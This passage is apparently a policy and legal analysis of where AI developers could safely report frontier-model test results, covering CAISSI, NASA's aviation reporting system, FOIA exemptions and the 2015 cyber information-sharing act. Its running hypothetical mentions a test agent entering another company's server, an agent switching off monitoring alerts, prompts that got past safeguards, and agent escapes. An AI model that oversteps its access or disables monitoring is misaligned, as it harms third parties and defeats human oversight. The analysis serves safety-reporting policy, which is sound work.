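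Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, and the government has long maintained that this applies even to information a private person works out independently. A model that answers a weapons question correctly and in detail might therefore produce Restricted Data on a company laptop. The tester may lack the clearance to hold it, or even the knowledge to recognize it. Sharing it is a serious crime if the sender intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used to do so. A good-faith report to NIST should not meet that test, but ordinary email is still the wrong way to send it.

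A non-punitive rule for reports does not solve either problem, because any offense would happen before there is anything to report. The developer needs permission before the test. The British government chose this approach for sexual imagery in November 2025, when it announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether a model can generate child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The government also planned an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and to protect testers' wellbeing. A developer should check the final legislation and any regulations under it before relying on this permission.

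The British approach does not deal with computer intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the UK's main hacking statute, which dates from 1990, may have a gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes cyber harm. Authorization in Britain also would not protect a developer's staff in California, who would still need permission under US law before running the test.

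## Choose the body that receives the results

A developer's exposure depends partly on who reads its report and whom that person answers to. NIST has no enforcement powers, but a careful lawyer would also check other things before sending it a log of failed safeguards.

### What a recipient needs

The receiving body should have no enforcement powers over the companies that report to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and rail. It finds that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. If a voluntary scheme sends reports straight to a regulator, the prospect of a fine keeps people from reporting.

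The body also needs to be legally independent of the agencies that do have those powers. Two agencies in the same department answer to the same secretary, who can usually ask either for its files. A developer should find out who can dismiss the head of the receiving body and who can order its staff to hand over a report.

The body's staff must have the technical skill to judge the reports they receive. They may have to tell from Developer A's log of 20 attempts whether the testers tried hard, then assess a report on virology a month later. The body also needs secure buildings and computers, because such logs would help attackers.

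Stable funding is easy to overlook, but it matters because a recipient that loses its budget still holds records of companies' weaknesses and has fewer staff to protect them.

Finally, developers must trust the body to keep its word, and the public must trust it not to hide bad news as a favor to developers. Secrecy reassures developers but makes the public more suspicious, so no candidate is likely to be trusted equally by both.

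### How NASA came to hold pilots' reports

The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes. On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet flew into a Virginia mountain while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

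The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting program in 1975 and promised limited immunity. It soon concluded that pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so it asked NASA, which does aviation research but regulates no one, to receive and analyze the reports instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA's system opened in April 1976.

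A pilot who has descended below an assigned altitude, for example, writes a report of what happened. On the paper form, the pilot's name and contact details go on a strip at the top. NASA staff first check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. They send accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's identity attached.

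Experienced aviation specialists then read the remaining reports. They may call the pilot to clarify a detail, and if they see an urgent hazard, they send an alert that does not identify the reporter. NASA then tears off the strip, stamps it with the date and mails it back to the pilot without keeping a copy. Staff also remove or generalize other details that could identify the people or the airline before adding the account to a public database. The pilot then has the only proof of having reported, and NASA no longer has a name to disclose if someone demands it.

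The FAA makes two promises of its own, because NASA cannot waive another agency's penalties. One is section 91.25 of the federal aviation rules, which bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, except for accidents and crimes.

The other promise is a waiver of sanction, which the FAA sets out in its Advisory Circular 00-46. It applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar data. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if

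- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Developer A would get limited benefit from this design. Under the ASRS rules, NASA would refer the server entry to the Justice Department as a possible crime, along with the reporter's name. The 6 safeguard failures would pass the screen, but they probably involve no violation for a regulator to waive.

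Removing the name would not help Developer A much either. ASRS receives thousands of reports a month from a very large workforce, so a report without a name is hard to trace. But a report on an unreleased frontier model can only have come from a handful of companies, and a specialist who reads the log may recognize the model from its style. A channel for AI test results can copy NASA's separation from the FAA and the FAA's bar on using reports for enforcement, but it cannot rely on anonymity.

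ASRS is also less independent financially than legally, because the FAA pays for most of it. The arrangement has lasted half a century, which suggests that an enforcement agency can fund the body that receives reports without controlling it, at least when the agency wants the information.

### Offshore oil and the statistical pledge

A statistical agency receives the reports in SafeOCS, a reporting program for the offshore oil and gas industry. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department set up the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) to regulate drilling in federal waters. BSEE wanted to hear about near misses, but it also inspects rigs and fines their operators. In 2013, it agreed that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, part of the Transportation Department, would collect the reports.

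Companies and workers send their reports to the statistics bureau. Its staff and hired engineers, who are bound by the same confidentiality rules, look for common causes and publish totals and lessons. BSEE gets the published results but not the identifiable reports. BSEE also requires operators to report certain equipment failures, and since 2016 it has had them send those reports to the bureau too.

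The protection comes from the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and reenacted in 2018. If an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes, nobody may use it in identifiable form for anything else without the respondent's informed consent. The law defines a statistical purpose as describing or analyzing groups without identifying the individuals or organizations in them. It rules out regulatory, law enforcement and court uses, and disclosure under FOIA. An employee or agent who willfully discloses protected information commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The statistics bureau's own statute also shields a filed report and the company's copy of it from legal process, but that protection does not automatically extend to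 the underlying equipment logs.

On paper, this protection is stronger than anything NASA can offer a pilot. But the statute prevents helpful uses of a report along with harmful ones. If Developer A told a statistical agency that its model's safeguards fail in 30% of attempts at a cyberattack task, the agency could include the figure in an annual total, but it could not warn the NSA about the model or ask the developer to delay the release.

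Totals also protect confidentiality less when few companies report. If the agency published that two developers had recorded nine agent escapes between them, a developer that had recorded five would know that a rival had recorded four, and in such a small field it could probably guess which rival. Statistical agencies usually withhold a figure when too few respondents contribute to it. With half a dozen frontier developers, they would have to withhold most of the useful figures.

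### CAISSI at the end of 2026

The published case for NIST predates most of the recent trouble. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents that would also take reports of dangerous capabilities. It called NIST the natural agency to run the hub because NIST works closely with companies without regulating them and already runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalog of software flaws. The paper compared NIST's position to NASA's in the aviation system.

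NASA has never belonged to the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA. NIST is similarly separate from the Justice Department and the FTC, which are both outside the Commerce Department. But it shares a department with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An information barrier between the two agencies would offer little protection unless it also bound the secretary.

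The proposal also reduced the distance from enforcement agencies that made NIST attractive. Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff share credible threats with the leadership of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense Departments, and relevant incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC. A developer's lawyer would notice that a report can reach a prosecutor through this sharing. They wrote that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against companies that report voluntarily, but did not specify the steps.

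Money is a more immediate problem. CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub alone would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Even the low estimate would use up CAISSI's entire allocation and leave nothing for testing models. NIST's vulnerability database is a warning. The agency cut back its analysis of new entries in early 2024, and thousands piled up.

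CAISSI has no permanent leader either. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, ABC News reported on November 8. No permanent appointment appears to have been made public by early December. The vacancy matters for a reporting channel because an acting official's promise of confidentiality may not hold after that official leaves.

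The center's independence from the White House has been shrinking since spring. On October 12, CNA relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, about when the first director started and left. The two officials were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may well be true, but the move would put people who know developers' test results in a policymaking office.

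In November, the administration removed Cairncross, one of the two supervisors, and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites a person familiar with the change who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Until the Senate confirms Davies, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the cyber office and she works there as an adviser, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which cited Axios. If the reporting line still runs through that office, some of CAISSI's senior staff now answer to the head of the US intelligence community.

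### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that they would answer to the president and his chief of staff. Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the body has no statutory authority.

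Ferguson's seat on the task force is the biggest problem for a non-punitive channel. The FTC, which he leads, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and he can now sit in meetings where other officials discuss what developers have told the government. None of the public accounts shows that the task force has passed a developer's report to the FTC, but developers can't be expected to assume that what Ferguson hears in those meetings won't affect his work there.

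The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reported that the task force's leaders warned AI companies that week against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", and that Michael would build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover both halves of Developer A's findings, and a Pentagon official would be in charge of its design.

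The tone had softened a month later, when the task force met on November 12, but accounts differ on who would get legal protection. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. It also says Ferguson attended. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, says the task force discussed reporting "without fear of legal consequences" for critical infrastructure operators, and separately mentions Michael's progress on reporting standards for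 AI developers.

Two of the three accounts therefore describe help for the victims of attacks. On that reading, the owner of the server that Developer A's agent entered might get relief, but Developer A would not. Even on the more generous reading, the task force can only urge agencies to hold back, and most regulators have much longer than 12 months to bring a case.

The December 3 meeting with the companies that signed the White House accord did not settle which body should receive the test results. CNA reported that the companies will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. A board committee may review test results well, but it is part of the company.

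### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Some people think CAISSI's move toward the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. ABC also reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding and support. On this view, a center with $10 million and an acting director has little independence worth protecting, and a neglected agency cannot keep secrets for long.

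A stronger argument for placing the receiving body close to the president is that he can direct other agencies. CAISI cannot stop the Bureau of Industry and Security from using a developer's report, and it cannot bind the Justice Department. A body close to the president might obtain an order forbidding officials at both agencies to use protected reports, but an office at NIST that gets little White House attention probably could not.

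But the president or his successor can withdraw whatever the president grants. Cairncross went from helping to run CAISSI to being unemployed in about seven months. In October, the task force reported to Susie Wiles as chief of staff. Stephen Miller now has that job, and replacing Cairncross was one of his first tasks, according to the person quoted by Hindustan Times. More money would help CAISSI pass the tests of skill and stable funding, but not the test of legal distance. Critics quoted by ABC News already worry that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry.

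### The other candidates

The NSA is the strongest candidate to receive cyber results. It has deep expertise and secure facilities, it does not regulate AI companies, and its director already decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers. However, Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, requires agency heads to report specified federal crimes by outsiders to the Attorney General, under procedures agreed with the Justice Department. Developer A's lawyers would want to know whether a test agent's entry into a server falls under those procedures. The public would also see very little of what the NSA learned, and the agency is not an obvious choice to receive findings about chemistry.

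The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, already collects incident reports. Croxton and colleagues considered it as the alternative to NIST but saw no reason to believe it had expertise in chemical, biological or nuclear threats. CISA is also closer to enforcement than its reputation suggests. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure lets it subpoena companies that fail to report a covered incident and refer them to the Justice Department. The Secret Service, which investigates computer crime, belongs to the same department as CISA. CISA's funding also looks uncertain. In November, senators questioned Trump's nominee to lead the agency about proposed cuts to its budget and staff, Hindustan Times reported.

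Contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, for the government. These laboratories have classified computers and staff cleared to handle nuclear weapons information, so they could take results that would be unlawful to store on a developer's laptop. They have no power over AI companies, but they buy and use the companies' models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms.

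Most of those laboratories belong to a broader category, the federally funded research and development center, which is a research organization that a private contractor runs for a government sponsor. Federal procurement rules require these centers to act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest, and give them access to sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot see. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several centers, provides the closest precedent for company reports. In the FAA's data-sharing program for airlines, MITRE holds flight data and safety reports from dozens of carriers, and the FAA sees combined results that don't identify any airline. But a center depends on its contract. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the main public list of software vulnerabilities was about to lapse, and CISA extended it at the last moment.

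If a statistical agency receives the results, it should probably be one outside the Commerce Department, which rules out the Census Bureau. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, already surveys companies about their research under CIPSEA. It has no staff to read agent logs and would have to hire or borrow some.

Developers could also report to a body of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities with one another. The nuclear industry has run a similar organization since 1979, when operators learned from the accident at Three Mile Island that one company's failure could shut down all of them. An industry body has the necessary skill and the developers' trust, but a plaintiff can subpoena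 it like any other private organization, and the government learns only what the members choose to pass on. Wei and Heim concluded that reporting databases contribute meaningfully to safety learning only when both industry and government support them. Their example is a directory of dam failures that draws on federal programs, engineers and private collections.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, looks better than CAISSI on several of the criteria. It has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, if CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of that. It has tested American frontier models before release. No British research official can fine a company in California or put its model under export control.

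Sending the report to London would still protect Developer A much less than it seems to. The original stays in California, where it is subject to American subpoenas, and US prosecutors can request the British copy under a treaty on legal assistance. Britain also has its own freedom of information law, and British officials would decide how its exemptions apply. Developer A may need a US export license before it sends detailed technical information about a model to a foreign government. The American government, which has the power to act on the finding, might hear of it late or secondhand. The UK institute makes more sense as a second reader, whose opinion a developer can compare with CAISI's if the two disagree about how serious a failure is.

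| Body | Enforcement power | Distance from enforcers | Skill | Secure facilities | Funding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None | Poor: same department as export controls, White House supervision | Good across subjects, but few staff | Some, including classified testing | $10 million a year | Developers know it, but its independence is in doubt |
| NSA | None over developers | Mixed: must refer some crimes | Excellent in cyber | Excellent | Strong | Low with the public |
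| CISA | Some, under the 2022 law | Poor: same department as the Secret Service | Good in cyber only | Good | Facing proposed cuts | Fairly good with companies |
| National laboratory or research center | None | Good, if the sponsor does not enforce | Good, especially in nuclear and biology | Excellent at the laboratories | Depends on the contract | Fairly good |
| Statistical agency | None | Excellent, by statute | Weak in AI | Good for data, not for classified results | Usually steady but small | Good, but it cannot warn anyone |
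| Industry-run body | None | Good, but open to subpoena | Excellent | Varies by member | Members' dues | High with developers, low with the public |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Good in law, weaker in practice | Excellent | Good, but cannot receive all US secrets | About $80 million a year | Good, though foreign |

### Separating storage from analysis

No candidate passes every test, but the functions don't all have to go to one body. A research center outside the Commerce Department could store the identifiable reports, and CAISSI's specialists could go there to read them. They would take back their analysis but not the reports, so neither the secretary nor a White House office could get a copy from CAISSI. The center's sponsor would have to be an agency with no enforcement interest in AI, and the contract would have to last longer than one budget year. This arrangement would cost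 more than a mailbox at NIST and be slower, which matters when a release is four weeks away. Officials could still ask the specialists what they had read, so the contract would have to restrict what the specialists may repeat.

The channel could also send different findings to different bodies. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programs at the FAA for different groups of aviation workers, and they suggest that separate systems may be the only way to pursue both learning and accountability. Developer A's 6 safeguard failures could go to the research center, where nobody has a reason to punish the developer. The server entry would go to an incident system with stricter rules about who must be told.

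None of this exists as of December 2026, and CAISSI is still the obvious recipient of Developer A's report. Before sending anything, the company should ask for a written list of the people outside NIST who can open the report, and request an updated list when the Senate confirms a new cyber director.

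## Use the protections that existing law offers

Congress has passed no law for AI test results, so an agency that receives them must base its promises on statutes written for other purposes. Those statutes can keep most of Developer A's report from the public. They restrict some regulators, mainly when the report concerns cybersecurity, but place almost no limits on federal prosecutors and private plaintiffs.

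### Research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party to do specified research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay the other party. NIST uses these agreements often, and it required companies to sign one when they joined the consortium it formed alongside the AI Safety Institute.

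The governing statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, protects information for different periods depending on who produced it. NIST may not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company through the research, and this ban has no end date. NIST may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they are of a kind that a company would keep confidential. If Developer A hands over its log of 20 attempts and NIST staff then repeat the task 40 times, the log would stay protected for as long as it remained confidential, but a newspaper could request NIST's 40 results in the sixth year. The model would be obsolete by then, but its safeguards might still be in use.

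The protection covers only what NIST obtains through the agreement, so a log attached to an unrelated email could fall outside it. The research plan should therefore list the developer's own test results among the material the developer will share. The developer should also sign the agreement well before it has anything awkward to report, because negotiations could easily take longer than Developer A's four weeks.

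The statute bars disclosure but not use, so an FTC lawyer who obtained the log could rely on it. However, a company may be able to recover money if the government breaks the agreement. In 2008, the Court of Federal Claims held the Air Force liable for breaching such an agreement with Spectrum Sciences & Software, a small company whose proprietary data the Air Force had released to competitors.

A memorandum of understanding, like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, may not give a company such a claim. NIST did not state any confidentiality terms when it announced those two memoranda. A developer with a memorandum should ask whether it also counts as a research agreement under the statute.

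### Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information it received from someone outside the government. It requires no agreement, and two court decisions make it well suited to voluntary safety reports.

The earlier one concerned the organization that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. The organization wrote reports on safety events at their plants and gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency not release them. An anti-nuclear group requested the reports under FOIA. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, because information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. This is probably the closest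 court decision to Developer A's situation, and the agency in that case was a regulator.

The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual stores took in from food stamps. Lower courts ordered the release because the evidence did not show it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so Developer A should get one in writing before it sends anything.

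Developers' own publications could weaken the claim. Frontier developers usually release a document about a new model's safety tests, and if Developer A normally publishes its safeguard failure rates there, it will struggle to argue that it customarily keeps them private. The claim is stronger for the raw logs. The meaning of "commercial" is also somewhat uncertain. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. A log showing how a product performs should qualify, but an account of what an agent did on somebody else's server is less certain to. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also generally requires an agency to foresee some harm from a release before it withholds a record, and judges have disagreed about what this means for business information.

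The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who does so can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. The act covers more than trade secrets, including a company's processes, operations and style of work, and courts generally treat it as covering at least as much as exemption 4. So for most material that exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold, the act requires the agency to withhold it. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the act itself. The act also forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorize, so it does little to stop NIST from giving a report to another agency for official use.

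Neither law creates an evidentiary privilege. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the production of a document that a newspaper could not get, usually with limits on who may see it.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 comes closer to an evidentiary privilege than any other existing law that Developer A might use. According to the official text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024), if a company submits information under the act in good faith, nobody, including federal and state authorities, may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. The act also exempts the information and the submitter's identity from FOIA, and submitting the information does not waive legal privilege. An official who knowingly leaks the information faces up to a year in prison. These protections have no expiry date.

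However, PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §671*, an unofficial copy of the code, defines the Department of Homeland Security as the only eligible recipient. The same report emailed to NIST would get none of these protections.

The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The account of Developer A's agent entering the server would probably qualify if the server belonged to a water company, but almost certainly would not if it belonged to a small online shop. The 6 safeguard failures would qualify only in unusual cases, for example if the cyberattack task imitated a real utility's control system and so showed how well that system resists attack. The developer must also state on the report that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the act.

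Officials may still disclose a protected report to further a criminal investigation or prosecution, or give it to Congress. The word "directly" does not rule out derivative use, and anyone who obtains the same facts independently may use them freely. A company also cannot sue to enforce the act. Under the definition on govinfo, a submission is not voluntary if the department has used its legal authority to compel it. The definition also excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing decision, which could matter if Developer A later needed an export license.

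### The 2015 cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, here called the 2015 act to avoid confusion with the agency CISA, contains the broadest protections. Congress wrote it so that companies would warn the government and one another about hackers. The White House has already cited the act as a reason to withhold its AI testing framework.

The act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are roughly the technical details of an attack or weakness and the means of stopping it. Agencies must withhold them from FOIA requesters, according to the text on govinfo. Sharing them does not waive legal privilege, as it usually would for technical findings from an investigation that lawyers directed. A lawyer's memo on whether the server entry was a crime would not be a cyber threat indicator, so Developer A should still keep it out of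 the report.

The act restricts regulators in two ways. Federal agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, which include protecting computer systems and responding to a specific threat of serious economic harm. An FTC case over misleading advertising is not on the list. The second rule bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through an enforcement action. This would give Developer A a decent argument against an export-control directive based on its report. But a regulator that sued over the server entry would argue that the rule did not apply because the entry was unlawful. A state attorney general would face fewer restrictions than the FTC, because the list of purposes applies only to federal agencies.

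The list expressly includes investigating and prosecuting violations of the CFAA, so the 2015 act permits the use of Developer A's report that the developer's lawyers would fear most. Wire fraud is not on the list, although Ropes & Gray note that Executive Order 14409 makes it a prosecution priority along with computer fraud.

The act also blocks lawsuits over the sharing, but only if the company uses an approved route. Developer A can submit an indicator through a Homeland Security web form, email address or automated system, and then discuss it with NIST. If it goes to NIST first, it generally loses the protection from lawsuits but keeps the other protections, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The guidance does not have the force of law. The server's owner could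 still sue over the entry into the server, and the act's text on govinfo shows no provision that would keep the underlying logs out of discovery.

Indicators sent by either route reach the Justice Department. Homeland Security must automatically relay indicators to a group of agencies that includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Justice, according to the list on govinfo. When an indicator arrives another way, the government's procedures must ensure that all these agencies get it as quickly as practicable. Sharing this widely makes sense for a warning about foreign hackers, but an information barrier is meant to prevent it.

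The president could make the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, an approved entry point without new legislation. The act lets him designate a second agency to receive indicators under the same liability shield after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice. It excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA, from that role. The new entry point would still have to pass indicators to the Justice Department.

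### Which test results count as cyber threat information

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The definition of "cybersecurity threat" on govinfo covers any action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data. It does not require a human hacker, so it can include a test agent's actions.

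| Test result | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the model found in widely used software | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| The agent's route into the other company's server | Yes, for the technical details | It describes how someone could exploit the same weakness |
| A record of an agent switching off monitoring alerts | Probably | Monitoring is a security control |
| The prompts that got past Developer A's safeguards | Arguable | A court would have to treat the model's refusals as a security control |
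| The figure "6 of 20" on its own | Probably not | It does not describe how the safeguards failed |
| A general score on a hacking benchmark | Probably not | It identifies no particular threat or weakness |
| A biological-weapons score | No | It does not concern the security of an information system |

The government's guidance supports the first two answers. Its examples include a software publisher that reports a vulnerability in its own product and a researcher who reports a technique for entering an industrial control system. It also allows background information that a reader needs to understand the threat. On that basis, Developer A could probably include some of the agent's notes, but not the whole transcript. Before sending anything, it must remove personal information that it knows is there and is not directly related to the threat, such as customers' names that the agent copied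 from the server.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He would still update them to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

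Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is also set up to receive reports of software flaws. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear the program depends on the 2015 act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Ropes & Gray advised participants to confirm that what they exchange through Gold Eagle stays within the act's safe harbor.

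### Whether the 2015 act is still in force

As of early December 2026, the act is in force but will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025, when its original ten-year term ended. Congress later revived it through January 30, 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another extension on February 3, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive to the original expiry. A stopgap funding bill set the current expiration date, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

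The act has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants it to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On December 3, the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step toward a package that could combine government funding with that bill. The package's text was still under negotiation, and *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) did not mention the 2015 act.

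If the act lapsed, its savings clause would still protect information that companies had shared before it expired. The act would cover a report sent on December 12 only if Congress made the next renewal retroactive, which it did in February but need not do again. Daniel said he had not seen much change in information sharing while the act's future was uncertain. The uncertainty may have discouraged organizations that were not already taking part, though, and most participants in a new channel for AI developers would be newcomers.

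### NIST's building investigations

NIST already receives safety information about building failures under rules that Congress wrote for it. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, directs NIST to investigate serious building failures. Its investigations have included the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island and the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartments in Florida. NIST looks for technical causes and cannot punish the owner or builder.

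The act bars disclosure of safety information that someone gave NIST voluntarily if the information is not directly related to the failure under investigation and NIST's director finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing information of that type. The bar also covers any other agency that receives the information from NIST. A separate law, 15 U.S.C. 281a, keeps NIST's investigation reports out of lawsuits for damages over the matters they describe.

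These protections are limited. An engineer who tells NIST about a weakness in another building may get confidentiality, but the owner of the collapsed building gets none for records about the collapse. A similar rule for AI might keep Developer A's 6 safeguard failures confidential but not the server entry, if the entry were the event under investigation. The damages rule covers NIST's report but not the owner's original records.

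NIST cannot apply either law to AI models by agreement. The precedent is mainly useful to legislators, who can cite it against the objection that a measurement agency should not receive protected safety reports.

### What an agreement with NIST cannot do

NIST can promise to limit its own use of a report, name the employees who may open it, and warn the developer before passing it on. These promises cannot bind federal prosecutors, the FTC, state governments, courts or private plaintiffs.

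A developer that relies on a broader promise does so at its own risk. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers insured their wheat with a government corporation after its local agent told them that the whole crop qualified, although federal regulations excluded most of it. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover for the excluded wheat, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. A NIST official who assured Developer A that nobody would prosecute it would likewise be exceeding his authority.

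Even a prosecutor's promise may not bind other prosecutors. The federal appeals court that covers New York presumes that a plea agreement binds only the US attorney's office that signed it, unless the agreement shows that the parties intended it to apply more broadly.

The commerce secretary could order the Bureau of Industry and Security not to use protected reports, but the order would last only until he or a successor withdrew it. Putting it in a contract would help only if the terms were unmistakable, because courts otherwise do not read a government contract as giving up regulatory power. Executive Order 14409's confidentiality terms also depend on officials' continued cooperation.

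On the other hand, NIST may be able to promise not to volunteer a report to prosecutors. The main statute on referring crimes to the Attorney General, 28 U.S.C. 535, concerns offenses by government officers and employees, so it does not require NIST to refer a private company. NIST would still have to answer a valid grand jury subpoena. The promise also conflicts with the 2015 act, whose procedures send indicators to the Justice Department. Developer A may have to choose between the act's legal protections and NIST's promise when it reports the technical details of the server entry.

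NIST could also read the report without taking a copy. FOIA applies to records that an agency has created or obtained, so it would not cover a log that NIST's staff read only on Developer A's computers, though it would cover their notes. Developer A could still waive any legal privilege by showing the log this way, and the law against false statements would apply to what its engineers told NIST's staff.

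### What the Justice Department could add

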